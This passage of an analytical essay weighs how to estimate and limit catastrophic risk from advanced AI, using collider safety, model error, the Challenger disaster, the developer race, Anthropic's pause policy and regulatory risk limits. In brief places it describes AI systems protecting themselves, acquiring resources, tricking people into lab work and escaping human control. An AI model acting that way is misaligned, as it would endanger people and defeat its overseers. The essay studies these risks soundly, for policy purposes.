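The Moon argument also has a weakness. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon's surface at great speed and might break up before it could do any harm. One made by two beams colliding head-on would move much more slowly and might survive, so physicists had to make further assumptions. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argues that ordinary scientific standards are too loose for such work, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the whole world is at stake. It recommends assigning some experts to attack the safety case.

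Experience supports the advice. The physicist Frank Wilczek had theoretical reasons for thinking that colliders of that time could not produce black holes. Experts accepted the argument, but it depended on an assumption that many of them later abandoned because of developments in string theory. Nothing terrible happened, and physicists had other grounds for thinking such black holes harmless.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

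*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking in Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of anything complicated, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point into a general method and tried it on the Large Hadron Collider. When an expert calculates a risk, the result holds only if the argument is sound. The theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. This possibility is model error. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

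P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The overall risk is the risk the expert calculated multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

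P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the expert calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed.

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | About 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
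| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | About 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Lowering the calculated probability therefore achieves almost nothing. Checking the argument is far more useful, as is finding another that does not share its assumptions. If two independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only one time in a million. The colliders' defenders were therefore wise to offer evidence from the Moon as well as theory.

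A weakness of the method is that somebody has to guess how dangerous the activity would be if the safety argument failed. For a collider, most people would guess very low, since a flawed argument does not make the experiment itself dangerous and no physics experiment has ever come close to destroying the world.

Model error can also make an estimate too high. Suppose someone argues that advanced AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If there is an even chance that the argument is sound, and the risk is 2% if it isn't, the overall risk is 46%. That is still terrifying, but it's about half the original estimate. Anyone who uses model error to question an AI company's reassurances should apply it to the most frightening predictions too.

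### The engineers and managers of *Challenger*

Seven people died when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose only one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches.

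Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. The chance of such a run was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. The safe flights therefore gave very little evidence about which estimate was right, even though the two differed by a factor of a thousand. The accident gave far more, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

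Price uses the case to defend acting on expert judgement. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. They judged the danger partly from experience that they could not express as an exact number. Price thinks that estimates about AI differ from theirs only in degree. He argues that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, and that when they cannot avoid a choice, they have nothing better.

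The shuttle engineers had far more evidence about their risk than anyone has about superintelligence. They could examine seals that hot gas had damaged on earlier flights, and they knew how often other rockets had failed. The AI companies' record so far is even less informative than the shuttle's 24 safe flights, because most people who fear a catastrophe expect it from systems that nobody has built yet.

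### Why no calculation settles the question for AI

Physicists in 1945 knew which two quantities to compare, but nobody has a theory of advanced AI from which to derive a probability of catastrophe, so people reason through a chain of claims. In a typical chain, Häggström claims that it is possible to build a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, and that researchers may do so fairly soon. He adds that unless they make sure its goals fit human ones, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

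He argues that superintelligence is possible because evolution is unlikely to have made people as intelligent as anything can be, and because thinking is a kind of information processing, which doesn't require a brain. He accepts that how soon it will happen is less certain. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technical breakthrough. Even so, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century.

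Häggström's claim about goals rests on two ideas. A highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because it could achieve little otherwise. He also cites experiments in which current models misbehave despite their developers' efforts. A critic can accept all of this and still deny that such a machine would succeed in causing a catastrophe. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a deadly virus requires so many delicate steps in the right order that the attempt would probably fail. The usual reply is that an AI could persuade or trick people into doing the laboratory work. This makes an attack easier to imagine, but those people would still have to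 carry out the same delicate steps.

Modest disagreements about the probability of each step can produce very large disagreements about the probability of catastrophe. In this made-up example, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| | Someone builds superintelligence | Its goals conflict with people's | Nobody can stop it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
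| Middle view | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Pessimist | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% |

None of the numbers in the rows is absurd, and nobody has data that would rule any of them out. The method can also mislead in either direction. Splitting the story into ten steps and giving each an 80% chance produces an estimate of 11%, which is too low if some of the steps are nearly certain once the others have happened. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to build a weapon.

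### What a rough number can decide

Some experts think nobody should put a number on the risk. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that claims about extinction are not. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in the survey put the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80%, while others called it low and some said people know far too little to estimate it. Hinton, who has given figures himself, told CNN that anybody who does so is "just making a wild guess".

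Khlaaf's objection is strongest against people who present a guess as a scientific result, but it does not show that guessing is useless. A person who refuses to give a number must still decide whether to allow a training run, and if they allow it, they are treating the danger as small enough. A number at least lets others see how large the person thinks the danger is and dispute it.

Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. This can identify people who are good at predicting how fast AI will improve in the next few years, but nobody could check in time whether they are also good at predicting the end of the world.

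How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Jones found that, in his main case, heavy spending on safety was worthwhile if the risk was 0.5% but not if it was 0.1%. Anyone who thinks the risk is between 1% and 60% can therefore support the spending without choosing a figure, as long as the money would do some good. A guess is also good enough for deciding to study the danger.

These estimates are much less useful for deciding when to launch superintelligence. In the simplified version of Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 11%. A developer who used the AI researchers' median answer of 10% would therefore launch at once, while one who used their mean answer of 18% would wait more than two years.

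## Whether competition between developers changes what is permissible

Bostrom's formulas help a developer choose a launch date only if nobody else can launch first. If a company waits two years to make its system safer, a less careful rival may launch one in the meantime. Many people who build advanced AI despite fearing it defend their work on this ground.

In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race, which is that it would happen even without him.

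Preventing a greater risk can be a good reason for taking a risk with other people's lives. Suppose a drunk driver is taking 40 people along an icy road, with a 5% chance of a fatal crash. A sober passenger takes the wheel and cuts the chance to 1%. She is exposing 40 people to a risk of death without asking them, but nobody would blame her, because they are safer than they were.

Marginal risk is the risk that one actor adds to what would exist without it, while total risk is the chance of catastrophe from everyone's actions together. In the bus example, the total risk is 1%, but it would be 5% without the sober driver, whose marginal risk is therefore minus four percentage points. Defenders of companies like Anthropic want people to judge a careful developer by its marginal risk too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the danger of building AI depends heavily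 on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

### When a careful company joins the race

Suppose that other companies are already building advanced AI, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careful company is deciding whether to join them. It has a 30% chance of taking the lead, in which case its better methods reduce the risk to 6%. Otherwise its entry has only made the others hurry, and the risk rises to 12%. If it joins, the total risk is

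0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 12% = 10.2%

The developer would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk by entering, so it should stay out. With eight billion people alive, that is 16 million expected deaths. But a small change in any one of the four numbers would reverse the result.

| Number | In the example | Joining lowers the total risk if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the careful company leads | 30% | Above 33.3% |
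| Risk if it leads | 6% | Below 5.3% |
| Risk if it only speeds up the race | 12% | Below 11.7% |
| Risk without it | 10% | Above 10.2% |

Nobody can estimate these numbers to within a few points, and the people who make the estimates usually want to join. Their estimates may also contradict each other. If four companies each think they have a 40% chance of leading, some of them must be wrong, because the chances add up to 160%.

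A company that really did have a 40% chance of leading would lower the total risk of catastrophe to 9.6%, which is still almost one in ten. That total includes a 2.4% chance that the careful company takes the lead and the catastrophe happens anyway, probably because of its own system.

### Harm that no single company causes

Suppose five equally careful companies are racing, and the risk to everyone is 10% whichever of them wins. If any one company left, the other four would carry on and the risk would still be 10%. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own participation adds no risk, although there would be no risk at all if all five stopped.

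Parfit discusses a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons*, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made the outcome worse, since the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms no one.

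A company might reply that it cannot make the other four stop, and that leaving alone would achieve nothing. This is a fair defence against the demand that it leave. But it could also offer to stop if the others did, support a law that bound all of them, or continue at a slower pace. Comparing racing only with quitting leaves out these options, which might lower the risk most. Having them weakens the company's defence, just as the sober passenger's defence would be much weaker if she could have stopped the bus.

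### Responsibility for one's own work

Some philosophers think people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, even if someone else would do it otherwise. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because he would then be doing the weapons research himself.

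George's case is close to Anthropic's, since both could claim to make the outcome better by taking part. That is a stronger claim than saying somebody else would have done the same. An arms dealer who sells a gun to a murderer because another shop would have sold the same one makes nobody safer. If a careful developer does lower the risk, it avoids complicity by refusing to take part, but it fails to protect people it could have protected.

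The contractualist views discussed earlier give some support to both sides. If a company's entry lowers everyone's chance of death from 10% to 9.6%, then *ex ante* a farmer in Kenya has no complaint against its decision to enter. She still has a strong complaint against the companies together for the remaining 9.6% risk, and each of them shares the duty to answer it.

### A prediction that can make itself true

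Anthropic's stated bet depends on powerful AI "coming regardless". But rivals decide how fast to work partly by watching one another. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence induces others to race. Amodei hopes that rivals will also copy Anthropic's safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". As evidence, he reports that when job candidates choose Anthropic over other companies and cite one of its practices as the reason, those companies become more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but thezvi points out that a company in second place could set the same example.

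Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. Critics of a pause can point to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who in 2025 announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That plan makes it hard to believe that everyone in China would stop if the Americans did, although one company's plan is not national policy.

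Even if a rival carries on, it may take longer than the developer that stopped. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They consider this far too short, but six months would matter a good deal if safety research progressed as fast near the end of development as Bostrom expects.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

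Anthropic added marginal risk to its rules in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

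In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The February version promises a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.
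- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation the company gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. A pause by a single company would achieve least in that situation, so the omission follows from the argument. But the omission also means nobody has to delay when the total risk is highest. If every developer adopted the same policy, they could all race with poor safeguards without breaking their promises.

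The policy puts some limits on the use of marginal risk. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk when the total risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and a separate trust must approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small. These rules help guard against self-deception, although company insiders still make the decision.

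Like Anthropic, other developers have loosened their commitments. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. Each change gives the other companies another reason to expect their rivals will not wait.

### Calls to slow down

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for a way to stop the companies racing each other. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories of their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", included chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories wanted an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, so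 people could sign it without agreeing to change their own work.

Coxon drew a different conclusion about his own work when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of focusing on beating each other. He called on other staff to rethink their work too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

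His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. An employee can affect the race by changing what other people think as well as by withdrawing labour. By the reasoning of marginal risk, his resignation might seem pointless because the company could replace him, but a calculation that counts only the labour will underestimate the effect of leaving.

Four days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons, so it is unclear how much Coxon influenced him. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries,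 and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. But he insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Musk agreed with Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, however, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about dangers that arise before release. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

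On 30 November, Amodei asked the US Congress for binding rules, including a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and proposed that companies prove their safeguards before each new step. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that there were still no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

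David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups cannot. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that would burden smaller rivals. But a law could exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing them unnecessary costs.

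Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next major model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and related work, and that it will extend the delay if progress on security is too slow. Smaller research projects continued. Six weeks is a short time, but the delay came less than two weeks after the company's initial public offering. A leading company evidently has some room to wait despite competition, even without a law or a promise from its rivals.

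### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Trump objects to a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins at AI wins everything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to examine whether a country that believed this should still race. In their model, two countries each choose once, either to race to superintelligence or to pause for safety. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A pausing country is less likely to win, but if it does, its system is completely safe.

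A safe win is worth 1. Suppose that a safe loss is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −3, and the countries are equally advanced. If technological uncertainty is fairly low, a country that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The paper's formulas then give a country these expected results.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Country races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

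Each country does better by matching the other's choice to pause or race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The countries, by contrast, both want to pause, and they race only because they don't trust each other.

If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each country should pause even if its rival races. A joint pause is easier to reach when one country has a clear lead. If one country would win nine times in ten on equal terms, both should pause once a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Below that ratio, the leader may pause while the other country races to catch up.

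Scher and colleagues suggest how the countries might come to trust each other. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could track the chips and monitor their use. Their proposed agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

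Roussel and colleagues leave out much that matters. They expect that adding a third country would make a pause harder to sustain, and they assume that the race ends as soon as somebody wins. In their model, "pausing" means developing superintelligence slowly and safely, so their results do not show that a country would gain from never developing it.

The results also depend on how dangerous a government thinks racing is. If the risk were 1% instead of 15%, and racing gave the same speed advantage, two equal countries could sustain a joint pause only if a catastrophe were at least about 38 times as bad as winning was good. A government might well think extinction would be that bad, but it might not think the same of a disaster its country could survive.

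## How much risk is acceptable, and how to join that limit to safety conditions

A government that lets companies keep building advanced AI must decide how much risk to accept, whatever its rivals do. An acceptable-risk limit is the highest probability of a stated harm at which an activity may proceed. Ziosi and colleagues place this decision in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses the danger. A company that chose its limit after testing a model could pick one the model already met.

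### Limits proposed for AI and limits used elsewhere

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. In 2023 he put his own at 2%, a fairly permissive limit. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other dangers could wipe us out even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk. If extinction is all that matters, this makes sense only if AI would reduce the risk from other causes by at least two percentage points and a slower or safer kind of AI could not do the same.

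Price bases his limit on the airline accident rate. Commercial airlines fly about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, which he rounds to one accident per ten million flights. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said in December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that people need to be confident that the risk from AI is no worse than the one they already face from asteroids. He put the level they would accept at about 1 in 100 million a year (PC Gamer, *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports that Russell reached a similar figure from nuclear power. He argued that if society accepts a 1 in 10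 million chance of a meltdown each year, it should accept at most 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion for extinction.

| Source of the limit | Harm | Limit | Unit or period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Human extinction | 2% | All AI development, no period stated | AI may prevent other catastrophes |
| Price | A disaster that threatens the species | 1 in 10 million at most | Per flight, with no equivalent stated for AI | Airlines' accident record |
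| Russell | Human extinction | About 1 in 100 million | Per year | No worse than the risk from asteroids |
| American and European aviation rules | Loss of an aircraft through one type of system failure | 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour | Keeps the total from all such failures below 1 in 10 million |
| UK nuclear regulator | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000, with an aim of 1 in 10 million | Per year, for each site | Limits large accidents as well as each person's own risk |

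These figures are hard to compare because they use different units. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates yearly risks from the risk of a single event, such as the invention of a new technology. An AI system that ran all year at the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour would have a risk of about 1 in 114,000 a year, nearly 900 times Russell's limit, even though the aviation figure looks ten times stricter. Price's figure depends on what counts as a flight. If each new model counts as one and developers release 50 a year, the total risk is 1 in 200,000 a year. If each conversation with a chatbot counts as one, a billion conversations a day would bring 100 disasters a day.

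Russell's comparisons vary for this reason. He told Whitworth that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him saying "a factor of 10 to 50 million". The larger figure seems to come from comparing a total probability of extinction with a yearly limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a million times his yearly limit of 1 in 100 million.

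The comparison with asteroids also leaves out who causes the danger and what people get in return. Nobody chooses to impose an asteroid risk or benefits from it. People might refuse a smaller risk from AI if a company imposed it for profit, or accept a larger one for the sake of new medicines.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation lets operators leave faults rarer than about 1 in 100,000 a year out of one kind of safety analysis. For sequences of faults at the most hazardous plants, a typical cut-off is 1 in 10 million a year. These figures help decide where detailed analysis is worthwhile. It would be wrong to quote them as risks that Britain accepts, because the operator must still show by other methods that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

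### A probability to calculate

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to publish a "Compton constant", which The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) defines as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The article puts Arthur Compton's figure for the Trinity test at slightly less than one in three million, though he is usually credited with a figure of three in a million.

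The Compton constant is an estimate of danger, so a company that has calculated it still needs a limit to compare it with. Two companies could agree that their systems had a 1% chance of escaping and disagree about whether to build them. Tegmark's own estimate is 90%, a risk anyone would call too high, but a company that calculated 0.001% would still have to decide whether that was low enough.

An escape might also not end in extinction. If half of all escapes did, a limit of one in a million on extinction would allow a Compton constant of at most two in a million. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. That seems likely only if their figure is anywhere near as high as his.

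### Limits that tighten as deaths rise

Regulators often require worse accidents to be rarer. For example, ONR's target for people outside a nuclear site is no more than 1 millisievert of radiation from a fault that could happen more than once in 1,000 years, and no more than 100 millisieverts from a fault rarer than once in 10,000 years. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, gives a common reason for requiring accidents that kill more people to be rarer: society tends to worry more about many deaths in a single event.

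Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely more often than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. To keep the same average for an accident that kills *N* people, the yearly limit must be

(1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)

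With eight billion deaths, the result is about 1.25 × 10⁻¹², or once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

Some regulators tighten the limit faster as the number of deaths rises. In the Netherlands, the guide value for chemical sites falls with the square of that number, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer. Applying that rule to the British starting point gives a much lower limit for the risk of extinction.

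| Deaths | Yearly limit in proportion to deaths | Yearly limit by the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

Neither figure for eight billion deaths deserves much trust. HSE based its criterion on the risk that people had tolerated from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. That tolerance is weak evidence of what anyone would accept for a disaster 160 million times as large. The proportional rule also counts each additional death as equally bad, which conflicts with Parfit's view of extinction.

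Such a strict limit could forbid a project that made people safer. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 100 billion chance per year of causing extinction but could prevent asteroid impacts. It would fail the proportional limit even though, by Russell's figure, the risk it removed was 1,000 times greater than the risk it added. Model error would also prevent anyone from showing that a new system met the limit.

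HSE's limit on the risk to each person is a better standard for comparison because it doesn't depend on how many others are in danger. When an industrial risk is imposed on the public, HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as generally intolerable. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next decade, each person's risk is about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. Anyone who accepts Hinton's or Hubinger's estimate should conclude that AI development is too dangerous by an ordinary industrial standard, whatever they think about future generations. The argument doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk below about 0.1% over the decade.

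### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires a company that has met a limit to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The company may stop only when a further measure would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, divides risks into intolerable, tolerable and acceptable ones. Risks in the middle group are tolerable only if the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce them.

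This duty could be more demanding than the limit. Suppose a safeguard would lower a company's chance of causing extinction from two in a million to one in a million, preventing 8,000 expected deaths. American agencies value preventing a death at $10 million. At that rate the safeguard would be worth $80 billion, and the company might have to spend several times that before the cost became grossly disproportionate. Even at $1 million per death, it would be worth $8 billion. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that the test for gross disproportion should take account of large numbers of people dying at once.

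HSE is more cautious about enforcing this for what it calls purely societal risks. Its policy is not to enforce reductions in such risks, although companies should look to take cheap measures voluntarily. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would probably count as purely societal, because each person's own risk would be very small. An AI regulator that copied this policy would have little power over the danger it was set up to prevent.

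A more useful idea for AI is that some precautions are compulsory whatever the estimated risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the example of a guard on a machine with moving parts, which must be in place however briefly anyone uses the machine. An AI regulator could likewise require a company to isolate its test computers from the internet, even if the company calculated a tiny chance of escape. Such a rule would have been useful in the summer of 2026. But HSE acknowledges that new hazards may not have established good practice, so the regulator itself would have to work out many of the precautions for AI.

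### Small risks that add up

Häggström warns against using Aaronson's 2% as a limit for each new model. If it were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every release by other companies. With 35 independent releases at 2% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

| Risk per release | Total risk after 35 releases | Releases until catastrophe is more likely than not |
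|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.35% | 6,932 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0035% | About 693,000 |

Releases are not independent. If the danger depends entirely on whether one widely used training method is safe, all 35 models may be dangerous or all may be safe, and the total risk could remain 2%. At the other extreme, if at most one of the models could cause a catastrophe, the risks would add up to 70%. The risk per release may also change as models become more capable. Nobody can work out the total from one model's risk without knowing how the risks are related.

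A limit therefore has to cover a whole programme of research, or preferably the whole industry. To keep the total risk below 2% over 35 independent releases, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. The 2% also has to cover the risk from training and internal use.

Aviation rules already divide a total this way. Regulators decided that system failures should cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that about 100 types of failure could destroy an aircraft, so they allowed each type no more than one accident in a billion flight-hours.

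Dividing the total acceptable risk among AI companies would be harder, because they compete. If a regulator gave out shares in order of application, it would reward companies for hurrying. If it auctioned them, the richest company could buy the right to endanger everyone else, although the government could spend the money on safety research. Equal shares would encourage companies to split into several smaller ones. The regulator could instead give shares to the projects with the largest public benefit, but it would have to judge which medicines or inventions were most likely to result.

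### Proposals that join technical and ethical conditions

British safety law allows a ban on either technical or democratic grounds. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) will consider banning an activity if the risk is very high and no one can be confident that any reasonable control would work. The government banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so hard to prevent. HSE will also consider a ban if experts think the controls are adequate but society rejects the risk through its democratic processes. Such bans are rare, partly because stricter rules are often enough to reassure the public.

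The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would apply similar conditions to AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Whitworth reports that the 800 signatories included Russell but not Altman or Amodei.

Requiring both conditions would prevent experts from imposing a risk that the public rejected, and prevent the public from authorising a system that most experts thought would escape control. But scientists who agreed that the risk was 1% might still disagree about whether that was safe, so the scientific condition also involves a moral judgement. Scientists also disagree about the size of the risk, as the AI Impacts survey found. The statement does not address how to share the benefits, and it covers only superintelligence, so somebody would have to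 decide in advance which training runs might produce it.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He proposes 16 conditions for such experiments, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics.

- To avoid harm, the experimenters should check that there is no other reasonable way to learn the same thing, contain and monitor the risks, scale up gradually, and be able and willing to stop.
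- To do good, they should have reason to expect social benefits and make clear who is responsible for what.
- To respect people's autonomy, they should inform those affected, get approval from democratically legitimate bodies, and let people influence the experiment or withdraw from it.
- To be just, they should protect vulnerable people, distribute dangers and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

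Most of these conditions don't require anyone to know the probability of harm, which makes them well suited to AI. However, a project that risked extinction could not meet the conditions on withdrawal, reversal and compensation. Treating every condition as a strict requirement would therefore forbid any research with a real risk of extinction. If success on some conditions can make up for failure on others, a regulator has to decide how much containment would offset people's inability to withdraw.

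### One training run through a joint procedure

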